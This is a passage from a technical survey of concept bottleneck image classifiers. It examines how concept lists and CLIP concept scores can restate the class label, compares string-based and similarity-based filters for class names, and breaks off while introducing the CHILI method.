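# Class-name mirroring in concept bottleneck models: when concepts reproduce the label

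## What a concept bottleneck is, and what it means for a concept to repeat the class

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores the input on a fixed list of human-readable concepts, such as "red plumage" or "pointed beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The design comes from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how neural networks work in terms people can understand. Most CBMs classify images.

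The design's appeal depends on the concepts being evidence for the class. If the model predicts "parrot" from "pointed beak" and "red plumage", a person learns something about the decision. But if one of the concepts is "parrot", or if the "pointed beak" score rises for every parrot whether or not its beak is visible, the second step just copies an answer the first step already reached. This failure can be called *class-name mirroring*, because the concept scores reproduce the label without giving any evidence for it.

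### The two steps

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A network g takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs k numbers, c = g(x), one *concept score* per concept. A function f maps these scores to a class, so the whole model is y = f(g(x)). The part of g that produces a single concept's score is a *concept probe*, and f is the *label head*, usually one linear layer. With a linear head, the total for class i is Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ plus a constant, and concept j contributes Wᵢⱼcⱼ. For their bird task, Koh and colleagues used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as concepts. For knee x-rays, they used ten clinical variables that radiologists consult when grading arthritis.

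Advocates of CBMs promise that a person can read the model's decision and correct it. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs, illustrate this with a picture of a living room. The model scores the picture high on "indoor" and, wrongly, 0.8 on "bed". Someone who spots the mistake can set "bed" to 0 and rerun the label head, whose prediction then moves towards "living room". This kind of correction is called an *intervention*. In the knee task, replacing two of the ten scores with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues note that interventions are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones.

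They also compared three ways of training the pair. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the annotated concepts, and f separately learns to predict the class from those annotations. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising the class error plus a weight λ times the concept error.

The choice of training method affects what the label head can learn. An independently trained head sees only true concept labels during training, so it cannot learn to use any other information in the predicted scores. Sequentially and jointly trained heads can, because they are trained on those scores. On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the test photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network with no concept training 17.5%. Koh and colleagues note that the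 joint model may modify the concepts to improve its class predictions. That freedom improves accuracy but makes it uncertain what the modified scores measure.

### Side channels

A strict bottleneck can match an ordinary network only if the concepts contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the class. Knab and colleagues write this assumption as y ⊥ x | c, which means that, given the concepts, the image adds no information about the class. Real concept sets seldom satisfy it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model whose concept set lacks "scales", which will do badly on reptiles.

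One common fix is a *side channel* (also called a "residual" or "sidepath"), a second input that carries image features past the concept layer to the label head, so that the prediction becomes f(c, ψ(x)). This recovers accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that the extra path may implicitly infer the concept that a person is trying to correct. In the model of *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for instance, an intervention updates the path from concepts to class but leaves the side channel at its old value. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the worst case, in which a single side-channel neuron encodes the class, a linear head uses that neuron, and the concepts go unused.

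Developers can see a side channel in the architecture and switch it off. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the image. But class-name mirroring needs no side channel, because the concept scores themselves contain the class information under the concepts' names. A model with this problem can therefore score a perfect 1.

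It also doesn't seem safe to assume that a side channel will keep extra information out of the concept scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested a related idea on synthetic data, namely whether residual connections stop concept scores from reacting to parts of the input unrelated to the concept. They did not, and with the deeper concept predictors this sensitivity stayed close to its maximum.

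### Bottlenecks without annotated concepts

Koh and colleagues needed people to annotate the concepts, which is slow and expensive, and most datasets have no such annotations. Recent CBMs avoid manual annotation by using a language model to write the *concept list* and a vision-language model to score the images against it.

The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs to give each true pair a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and each mismatched pair a low one. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "orange fins" can therefore replace a person's judgement of whether the photograph shows orange fins, though the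 two may not always agree.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the pipeline that many later CBMs copy. It has four steps.

1. GPT-3, a language model, receives prompts for every class: list the features most important for recognising it, list the things commonly seen around it, name its superclasses. Two sample answers show the format. The printed prompt opens with "goldfish", whose features include orange fins, a small mouth and a long, flowing tail. Filters then thin out the pooled answers.
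2. CLIP scores every training image xᵢ against every concept tⱼ. The result is a matrix P with entries Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ)·E_T(tⱼ), where E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders.
3. A matrix W_c maps the features of some image network, which need not be CLIP's own, to one number per concept. Training adjusts W_c until each concept's numbers across the training images rise and fall with the matching column of P. The measure of agreement is a cosine similarity between the two columns, after standardising them and cubing every entry so that the images with the strongest scores count most.
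4. A linear label head W_F learns to predict the class from those numbers, under a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the model had 4,505 concepts and classified 72% of the images correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary network underneath. It was built without anyone labelling concepts. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) follows the same recipe with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) explains that two other CBMs, LaBo and Post-hoc CBM, skip the third step and apply the label head directly to CLIP's similarity scores.

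The only remaining human input is the class names, which seed the concept list, and the class labels, which train the head. The probe for "orange fins" is trained to predict CLIP's similarity score for that phrase, so anything besides orange fins that affects the score can also affect the probe.

### When the concepts are the class names

In an extreme version of this kind of model, the concepts are the thousand class names themselves, such as "goldfish" and "great white shark". Each name's score is its CLIP similarity to the image. The label head is the identity matrix, so every class has weight 1 on its own name and weight 0 on all the others.

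Write v for CLIP's embedding of the image and tₖ for its embedding of the k-th class name, both scaled to length 1. The concept scores are cₖ = tₖ·v. The prediction is

argmaxₖ (I c)ₖ = argmaxₖ cₖ = argmaxₖ tₖ·v,

which is the class whose name lies closest to the image. That is CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classifier, "zero-shot" because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The CLIP paper also multiplies the similarities by a constant and converts them to probabilities, but neither operation changes which class comes out on top. It even describes the classifier in matching terms, as a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates from the class names.

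So an opaque image classifier has become a concept bottleneck model without any change to its behaviour. For a picture of a goldfish, its explanation for the label "goldfish" is the concept "goldfish".

Awkwardly, this model does well on the usual criteria. Its label head is as sparse as a working head can be, with one non-zero weight per class. Its concepts are complete in the sense of y ⊥ x | c, since the true values of "is a goldfish", "is a great white shark" and the rest determine the class exactly. It has no side channel. With the best CLIP model of 2021, it reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72% for Label-free CBM, though the image encoders differ too much for these figures to show which concept list is better. A person can also intervene by raising the score of the correct class name, but this amounts to giving the model the answer.

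Class names work only as far as CLIP associates them with the right images. ImageNet has classes for both the machine and the bird called "crane", and the word alone does not separate them. On Birdsnap, a dataset of similar-looking bird species, the best CLIP model gets 49.5% from names alone, according to *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024). *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) describes an experiment that removed 200 class names from a concept set, one at a time. Some classes lost accuracy without their own name and others did not. The explanation offered is that the names of those other classes were never discriminative enough in CLIP's space.

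### Three routes to the same failure

Few people would defend the identity-matrix model as interpretable, but CBMs that people do defend can drift towards it in three ways.

The concept list may contain *class-name concepts*, which restate the class by its name, a synonym, or a paraphrase that fits it alone. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained a CBM on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of ten classes, without filtering the list, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". Paraphrases are harder to catch. For example, their printed list for "scuba diver" includes a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus, which is a reasonable definition of the class.

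A list with neutral wording can still have *class-tracking scores*, meaning that a concept names a real feature but its score follows the class. For example, a goldfish photographed head-on may have its tail out of sight. If the score for "a long, flowing tail" stays high because the picture is clearly of a goldfish, the explanation includes a tail that nobody can see. Debole and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example from celebrity photographs, in which a model raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

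The last route is through *irrelevant concepts*, which have no meaningful relation to the data (a random string of letters is the extreme) but whose scores still help to classify it. Debole and colleagues note that popular CBMs contain irrelevant or non-visual concepts that affect their decisions. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* describes an earlier experiment that supports this. A linear classifier trained on true yes-or-no concept labels reached almost 100% accuracy, so the concepts were sufficient for the task. A classifier trained on CLIP's scores for the same concepts did very badly when checked against the true labels, with accuracy at times close to 0%. It had apparently learned to use concepts that should not have mattered.

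The literature has no settled name for the whole. Authors write about class names in the concept list, about trivial explanations or shortcuts, or about *leakage*, meaning information in the concept scores beyond what the concepts themselves express. Leakage has the most precise definition of these. In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation a concept leaks about the task when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), that is, when its score carries more information about the class than its true label does. (He also argues that some leakage is benign, and that a CBM with an incomplete concept set may need it.)

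The standard demonstration uses handwritten digits. The task is to tell odd from even, the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the experimenters delete every 3 and 4 from the data. Every correct concept label is then "no", so the model should do no better than chance. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) reported 67% accuracy in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. The model's concept scores are all low, but the differences between them retain enough of the data's structure to separate odd from even. Rounding each score to yes or no reduced accuracy to 50.5%.

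The term "leakage" describes class-tracking scores and irrelevant concepts reasonably well, but it fits class-name concepts badly. If the concepts are the class names, their true labels together already determine the class, so the concept layer as a whole has no further information about the class to leak. Rounding the scores returned the digit model to chance, but it would not stop a model from explaining the prediction "goldfish" with the concept "goldfish".

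## How class names get into the concept list, and how lists are filtered

Class names almost always get onto a label-free CBM's concept list unintentionally. They usually come from the prompts, which give the language model only the class name to work from. If the developer starts from a list of common words instead, some of those words are already class names. Developers therefore filter their lists, mostly by comparing the text of each concept with the class names, but they disagree about what counts as a class name.

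### Prompts built on the class name

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced LaBo in *Language in a Bottle*. They put each class name into five templates, such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", and collected 500 sentences per class from GPT-3. A sentence about a hen usually has the hen as its subject, as in one that GPT-3 produced, "The hen is brown and has a white chest." Yang and colleagues trained a smaller language model on 500 annotated sentences to cut GPT-3's output into short phrases. From the hen sentence, it should extract "brown" and "white chest", which don't contain the class name.

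Extraction doesn't always remove the class name. The candidates for "orange dahlia", a class in a flower dataset, included "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow". Sometimes the name also leads GPT-3 to describe the wrong thing. Asked about the flower "bird of paradise", it described birds. Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" after each class name in that dataset, which helped. On ImageNet, though, GPT-3 still described a computer mouse for a class of images of the animal.

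Label-free CBM uses prompts that elicit short bullet points, which leave less room for the class name, but the name can still appear as part of another word. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, used those prompts on medical images. For the class "eosinophil", a type of white blood cell, the answers included "a nucleus", "a cytoplasm" and "eosinophilic granules". Eosinophils are named for their granules, which absorb the dye eosin, so "eosinophilic granules" repeats the class name but also describes what a pathologist looks for. A filter that deletes the phrase to keep the class name out also removes real evidence.

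*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a decision tree that has its own concepts at every branching point, and it generates them with a more elaborate prompt. The prompt contains photographs of the class, its name, the names of its parent and sibling classes, and the concepts already found. Wang and Paschke ask for some traits that fit the parent class and some that set the class apart from its siblings. The photographs should make the answers more visual, but a good paraphrase of the class name would also satisfy a request for phrases that fit one class and none of its siblings.

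### General vocabularies

A developer can avoid prompting by taking concepts from a general word list. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) uses the 20,000 most common English words, following an earlier model, Discover-then-Name. That list was not compiled for ImageNet, but it includes the names of common things, such as "tiger" and "shark".

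Their model also shows how a class name can affect the concepts without being on the list. It starts from an ordinary image classifier. A small added network maps the classifier's image features into the space of a text encoder, and Sammani and colleagues train it so that an image's similarity to phrases like "an image of a goldfish" reproduces the classifier's own class probabilities. A concept score is then the similarity between the mapped image and a word. Nobody trains the label head. Its weight between a word and a class is the similarity between the word and the class phrase. Write f for the mapped image (as a row vector), C for the matrix whose rows are the word embeddings, and U for the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the class phrases. The class scores are

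(f Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = f (CᵀC) Uᵀ.

If CᵀC were the identity matrix, this would reduce to f Uᵀ, the similarity between the image and the class names, with no concepts involved. Sammani and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the CBM keeps the basic reasoning of the original classifier. It is also a reason to worry about mirroring, because deleting "shark" from C leaves the shark classes in U and in the training of the network that produces f.

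As a result, a word can receive a high weight because of what a class is called. The supplement to *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* gives examples. For "drake", a male duck, the top concepts include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word with the musician. For the parrot "African grey", they include "Tanzania", "purple" and "blue". For "hammerhead shark", in a run without a filter, "harpoon" and "lobster hammer" separate the class from "tiger shark". Sammani and colleagues take these two as descriptions of the animal's head, which could be right, but "hammer" is also part of the class name, and the label head gets its weights by comparing words with class names.

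They reply that the wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the total class score, and that the problem is much milder with Label-free CBM's concept list. But 0.01% may not be small for a single concept in this model, since 20,000 words contributing equally would each account for 0.005%. Even the words at the top of an explanation may all matter very little to the prediction.

### Names kept in the text on purpose

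Some CLIP classifiers keep the class name in their descriptions. They describe a class with phrases of the form "hen, which has a white chest", compute the image's similarity to each phrase, and average the results. Every phrase contains the class name, so the average can pick the right class even if the features add nothing. Roth and colleagues tested this in 2023 with WaffleCLIP, which replaced the written features with random words and strings of characters and performed comparably.

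Sammani and colleagues include one of these classifiers, DCLIP, among their CBM baselines, although it is doubtful that DCLIP meets the strict definition of a CBM. Under that definition, a concept such as "white chest" should have one score that every class can use, but DCLIP's "Hen, which has a white chest" is useful mainly to the class "hen".

### Filters that match strings

The simplest filter searches each concept for the class names. Wang and Paschke use a regular expression (a text-search pattern) that ignores capitalization, and discard any concept that contains a class name or part of one. They check each concept against every class in the dataset, including classes it does not describe. They say they do this to prevent "trivial shortcuts".

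LaBo keeps most such phrases but replaces the class name with one general word per dataset, so that "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". The replacement word is "bird" for CUB, "food" for a dataset of dishes and "object" for ImageNet. LaBo deletes a phrase if it contains all the words of a multi-word class name in a different order, as it did with "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake". Both rules check every phrase against all the class names.

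The examples that Yang and colleagues print show which concepts still get through the filter. The top three for the texture class "spiralled" include "tight, spiralling curls" and "consistent width throughout the spiral". One concept for "beef tartar" is "center of the tartare is still pink", which survives because it lacks the word "beef". One for the aircraft "737-200" is "first 737 to be equipped with winglets", which contains half the class name. The top concept for "hummus" is "chickpeas, tahini, olive oil, garlic, lemon juice". A string filter can't catch this because the word "hummus" is absent, but it is a recipe for hummus, and nobody can see garlic or lemon juice in a photograph of the finished dish.

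String matching can also delete too much. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to prevent this. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, explains an existing classifier by approximately rebuilding its internal activations from 25 named concepts per class. It is not a CBM, but it also needs a concept list without class names. The prompt asks for phrases of two or three words and forbids the class name and its synonyms. A filter then removes filler words such as "object", duplicates, and phrases that share a word with the class name. However, the filter keeps a phrase that partly overlaps with the name if it also contains a word for a visible attribute. These words come from lists of colours, textures, parts, shapes, movements, surroundings and materials.

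The exception is sensible because it keeps "red fur" for the class "red fox". As described, though, it would also keep "fox tail", since "tail" is on the list of parts. The filter checks only whether the phrase contains an attribute word, not whether that word is the one shared with the class name.

Sammani and colleagues go furthest in the other direction. From their 20,000 words they remove

- the class name and each word in it, so that "tiger shark" costs the list both "tiger" and "shark";
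- its synonyms;
- its parent classes, such as "fish" and "animal";
- other species in the same category.

They ask the language model GPT-4o mini for the related terms. Their prompt contains a sample answer for the fish "tench": fish, animal, cyprinid, carp, vertebrate. Filtering out these terms blocks most of the obvious one-word restatements of a class, but it depends on the model listing every related term. The supplement mentions "duck" as a meaningful concept among the top concepts for "drake". A drake is a duck, so the filter should have removed the word. Either GPT-4o mini failed to list it or the example comes from an unfiltered run.

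The stricter rule can also remove too much. If it were applied to one concept list shared by all ImageNet classes, it would remove "white" for every class because of "great white shark". Whether it should remove parent classes is also debatable, since "fish" is a reasonable thing to notice about a tench.

### Filters that measure similarity

Label-free CBM handles names by comparing meanings. Hu and colleagues describe its filters together with the thresholds they used. There are five steps.

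1. Delete every concept longer than 40 characters.
2. Compare each concept with each class name, using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The measure combines two encoders, CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2. Delete any concept whose similarity to any class exceeds 0.85.
3. Delete any concept whose similarity to another concept already on the list exceeds 0.9.
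4. For each concept, average CLIP's five highest activations on the training images. Delete the concept if the average is below a cut-off, which differs between datasets.
5. Train the concept probes, and delete the concepts that they cannot reproduce accurately.

Only step 2 targets class names. It can catch synonyms that a string filter would miss, such as "car" for "automobile" in the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model.

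Steps 4 and 5 probably make class names more likely to stay in the list. CLIP tends to give the name of an object a high score in pictures of that object, so a class name or close synonym should easily pass step 4. The probes in step 5 use features from an image network, which in Hu and colleagues' case had already been trained to predict the classes. Such features should reproduce a class-like concept well, but may do worse on a small detail that several classes share. Neither step was meant to deal with class names, and no step after step 2 works against them.

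The 0.85 cut-off was still in use in 2025, when Hu and colleagues applied it to all their datasets. Their label head also receives the image features directly, so class names on the list are not their only problem. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) reused the concept lists that Oikarinen and colleagues had published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including whatever had passed the original filters. For SUN397, a scene dataset, they generated a new list with the same prompts.

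They also added their own filter for specificity. Their model embeds text in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which general terms lie near the origin and specific ones lie further out. They delete roughly the fifth of concepts nearest the origin to remove words like "object" and "entity" that fit too many images. This improved accuracy for a given number of concepts. Most class names would pass the filter, though, because they are fairly specific. Sammani and colleagues also remove general words such as "animal", but they do so because they consider them too close to the answer.

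### One list, two filters

An example shows how the two approaches fail. Suppose a dataset contains the classes "orange" (the fruit), "goldfish" and "red-winged blackbird". The string filter deletes any concept that contains a full class name, and the similarity filter deletes any concept whose similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85. The similarity values below are invented, except for the 1.00.

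| Concept | String filter | Similarity filter | What the phrase is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "orange" | deletes | deletes (1.00) | a colour, and also a class name |
| "orange fins" | deletes | keeps (0.68) | a visible feature of goldfish |
| "red-winged blackbirds" | deletes | deletes (0.98) | a class name in the plural |
| "blackbird with red wings" | keeps | deletes (0.93) | a class name in other words |
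| "Agelaius phoeniceus" | keeps | keeps (0.79) | the scientific name of the same bird |
| "fruit squeezed for breakfast juice" | keeps | keeps (0.72) | a paraphrase of "orange" |
| "scarlet shoulder patch" | keeps | keeps (0.58) | a visible feature of the blackbird |

Both filters delete the colour orange. The similarity filter deletes it at any threshold, because the concept and the class name are identical strings, so their embeddings are identical and their cosine similarity is exactly 1. As a result, the model can't use the bare colour word for any class, including goldfish.

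The string filter also deletes "orange fins", which GPT-3 might well have generated for "goldfish". LaBo's replacement rule, as Yang and colleagues describe it, turns the same phrase into "object fins" on ImageNet, where "orange" is a class.

"Blackbird with red wings" passes the string filter because it doesn't contain the exact class name, "red-winged blackbird". LaBo's word-order rule might miss it too, since "red wings" differs from "red-winged". The similarity filter is more likely to catch it.

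The scientific name and the breakfast juice pass both filters. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.70 would catch them, but with these numbers "orange fins" would be only 0.02 below the cut-off, and other useful phrases would presumably be removed. The comparison is even less reliable when a class name has two meanings. If the text encoder places "drake" near the musician, "male duck" may score as dissimilar to the class name even though it is a definition.

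Both filters correctly keep "scarlet shoulder patch", since birdwatchers recognise the male by it. But in this dataset the phrase fits only one class, as a paraphrase of the class name would. It works as evidence only if its score responds to the shoulder in the photograph rather than to the whole bird, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

### Selection after the filter

Filtering usually leaves too many concepts, so developers select a subset. Most selection rules favor concepts that are close to one class or predict classes well, which works against the filter.

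LaBo's rule is the most explicit. For each concept c and class y, Yang and colleagues compute Sim(y, c), the average CLIP similarity between the phrase and the training images of that class. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives shares p(y | c) that add up to 1. The discriminability score of the concept is

D(c) = Σ_y p(y | c) · log p(y | c).

This is the negative entropy of the shares. It is lowest, at −log N for N classes, when the concept fits all classes equally, and highest, at 0, when the concept belongs to a single class. A class name scores about as close to 0 as a phrase can. Once class names are removed, the highest scores go to the phrases that come closest to identifying a single class. A second term, coverage, rewards a varied selection. The selected set maximises α times the sum of the D scores plus β times the coverage.

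In an illustrative example, the first term, discriminability, has far more influence than coverage. With ten classes, a phrase whose average similarity is 0.30 for one class and 0.20 for each of the other nine has a D score of −2.293, compared with −2.303 for a phrase that fits all ten equally. The difference is only 0.009, but Yang and colleagues set α to ten million on every dataset except ImageNet, where they used a hundred million. At ten million, the first phrase gains about 91,000 points over the second. On CIFAR-10, β was at most 10. The coverage term adds up one cosine similarity per candidate, so even with a thousand candidates it could not exceed 10,000 points.

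Any sensible selection rule has to prefer concepts that help tell classes apart. A concept like "has a shape" is useless because it fits every image. But D(c) can't distinguish a distinctive visible feature from a disguised class name, because both have high similarity to one class and low similarity to the others.

Yang and colleagues also asked annotators which of the ten images with the highest CLIP similarity to a phrase were described by it. On nine of ten datasets, the share of images that fit the phrase was lower with the selection step than without it. It fell from 23.1% to 15.6% for bird photographs and from 23.1% to 5.7% for CIFAR-10, and rose slightly for the skin-lesion dataset. So the phrases that best separate classes by CLIP score often have scores that don't follow their wording. This doesn't necessarily mean that the scores follow the class instead, because more distinctive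 phrases may be true of fewer images, and the CIFAR-10 images are so small that annotators struggled to see anything.

Wang and Paschke fit a sparse linear classifier to the concept similarities and keep the concepts with the largest weights. Akash and colleagues rank phrases by their similarity to the average image of the class, skipping any phrase whose similarity to an already chosen one is 0.80 or higher. A synonym of the class name that their word filter missed would probably rank near the top.

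### Accuracy with and without names

If these models' accuracy came mostly from class names, removing the names should lower it a lot. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with and without class names on five datasets, using 16 training images per class and a small CLIP model. The last column gives the accuracy of a *direct linear classifier*, which predicts the class from the image features without a bottleneck.

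| Dataset | Names removed | Names kept | Gain from names | Direct linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.29% | 37.53% | 0.24 | 39.42% |
| Food | 76.04% | 77.83% | 1.79 | 76.99% |
| Flowers | 92.37% | 93.18% | 0.81 | 95.89% |
| Textures | 64.78% | 65.37% | 0.59 | 68.74% |
| Human actions | 80.07% | 80.10% | 0.03 | 80.04% |

The names added 0.7 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

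LaBo's accuracy barely changes when class names are removed from its concept list, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether a list contains them. This may be partly because LaBo classifies by its descriptions and hardly needs the names, but the result doesn't establish that. LaBo's filter removes only the exact names and, as the examples above show, leaves fragments and definitions behind. The label head also learns from labelled images. With thousands of concept scores available, it may find a combination that functions like a class name even if no single concept resembles one.

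The same paper has some indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues built three concept lists for ImageNet, one from GPT-3 and two from human-written text in Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. They plotted the embeddings of each list's top concepts and the class names in two dimensions. The Wikipedia and WordNet concepts overlapped more with the class names than the GPT-3 concepts did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the Wikipedia and WordNet concepts tend to replicate class names, and that this explains why human-written text gives higher accuracy but less interpretability.

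The accuracy part of that explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well. With 16 images per class, WordNet reached 73.35% and GPT-3 72.60%, as expected. But with one image per class, GPT-3 led by 51.09% to 49.37%. One would expect the WordNet list to do best there, because names ought to help most when there are few labelled images. With all the training images, the three lists were within 0.2 points. The observation about overlap may well be right, but it is based on a picture.

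Sammani and colleagues report no accuracy for their model with the filter switched off. With a standard ResNet-50 network, the classifier that compares images directly with class names gets 75.8% on ImageNet, and the CBM built from the filtered vocabulary gets 73.9%. With their best network, the figures are 87.3% and 86.4%. The CBM is therefore nearly as accurate as the direct classifier, even though the filter removes the class names, their synonyms, their parent classes and their sibling species. Given the formula for the CBM's class scores, this is weak evidence that the remaining words describe the images. A text embedding in this model has 384 dimensions, and thousands of ordinary words should be enough to span them. If they do, some weighted sum of the remaining words reproduces the embedding of any deleted name.

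*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* also compares the general vocabulary with a list written by a language model. The general vocabulary did better by 2.3 to 2.9 points on all four networks tested, which the supplement attributes to spurious and invented associations in the language model's list. The supplement does not give the sizes of the two lists. If the general one was longer, as a 20,000-word list would be compared with the 4,505 concepts in Label-free CBM's ImageNet model, the extra concepts could account for some of the difference.

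## When the CLIP score for a visible feature follows the class instead

Removing class names from a concept list does not change the scores of the remaining concepts. "Red beak" passes any reasonable filter because it describes a visible feature of the northern cardinal. But CLIP may give the phrase a high score for every photograph of a cardinal, even one taken from behind, in which case the score would track the class rather than the visibility of the beak.

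Most CBMs that work without annotated concepts are exposed to this problem because they rely on CLIP. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 concept-based models, 28 of which use CLIP. One of those 28 is Label-free CBM, whose concept probes learn CLIP's errors along with its scores.

### Why "red beak" can mean "cardinal"

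The captions in CLIP's training data describe whole pictures, and nothing marks which pixels a word refers to. Captions that mention red beaks mostly accompany pictures of a few species. CLIP can therefore match captions to images quite well by placing "red beak" near pictures of those species, and the matching gets only slightly worse when the beak in a particular picture is hidden.

A simplified calculation shows what this does to a concept score. Let s be a direction in CLIP's space that all photographs of cardinals share, and let f be a direction that appears only when a red beak is visible. Suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular. A photograph of a cardinal is then v = a·s + b·f, with b = 0 if the beak is hidden. The phrase "red beak" is t = p·s + q·f, where p measures how closely training has tied the phrase to cardinals in general. The score t·v is

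- ap + bq for a cardinal with its beak in view,
- ap for a cardinal with its beak hidden,
- 0 for a bird that has neither.

For the score to measure only the beak, p would have to be zero, and CLIP's training gives no particular reason to expect that. If ap is much larger than bq, the score mostly reflects the species. Comparing cardinals with and without a visible beak gives bq, and comparing cardinals whose beaks are hidden with another species gives ap.

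### The same class with and without the feature

Kazmierczak and colleagues ran essentially this comparison. They chose triplets of two classes and a concept that belongs to the first class but not the second. One triplet is the orchard oriole, the least auklet (a small seabird) and "long tail". For each triplet, they drew three random sets of images: the first class with the concept present, the first class with it absent, and the second class. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the CLIP scores for the concept.

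The triplets came from three datasets. Ten came from ImageNet, with object parts such as "wheel" and "paw" as concepts. An extension of ImageNet called PartImageNet++ was used to locate the parts. Nine came from MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". The other ten came from CUB, the bird dataset.

The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images without the concept scored higher than images of the same class with it.

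| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 ± 2.45 | 18.09 ± 2.38 | 16.71 ± 2.75 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 ± 1.74 | 15.61 ± 1.65 | 12.73 ± 2.06 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 ± 1.93 | 19.18 ± 1.37 | 14.82 ± 1.80 | 40% |

On ImageNet, having the part in the picture raised the CLIP score by 0.17. Belonging to the right class raised it by 4.36, about 26 times as much, even when the part was missing. On MonumAI, the two differences were 0.07 and 1.38. On CUB, birds without the visible feature scored slightly higher than birds with it. A score that ignored the feature would fail half the time, so CUB's 50% failure rate is no better than chance, and a 40% rate is only a little better.

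The bird result is less solid than it looks, though. CUB has no suitable record of where each concept appears, so Kazmierczak and colleagues located the concepts with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts. One of their triplets requires images of a whip-poor-will without a "brown or grayish body". A whip-poor-will is brown and grey all over, so it is hard to see how a photograph could show the bird and not the feature. The detector presumably missed the feature in many of that triplet's "absent" images. Such mistakes make the two sets more alike and push the failure rate towards 50%.

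Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images lacking a part are more often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. This bias also makes CLIP look worse at detecting the part than it is.

The size of the class effect also calls for caution. The ImageNet triplets pair very different classes, such as a tiger cat with a gondola for the concept "tail", or an analogue clock with a goldfish for "dial". A gap of 4.36 between a clock and a goldfish doesn't prove that CLIP has identified the class, because recognising a generally clock-like object would produce the same gap. The CUB pairs are closer, since both classes are birds, but the gap is still 2.88. Neither bias in the "absent" sets accounts for that gap, because the orioles with their tails in view also outscore the auklets by about as much.

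There is good evidence that the scores follow the class, or something close to it, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about the visible feature. On ImageNet and MonumAI, they probably contain a little.

### CHILI

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a remedy called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It is meant to keep the part of a CLIP score that comes from the concept itself and discard the part that comes from its surroundings. It doesn't require further training of CLIP.

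The method uses the structure of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, small units that gather information from the patches into a summary of the image. The final image vector is a sum of contributions from every layer, head and patch, plus some remaining terms. The CLIP score therefore splits up the same way:

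S(I, T) = Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ Aᵢ,ₗ,ₕ(T) + ε

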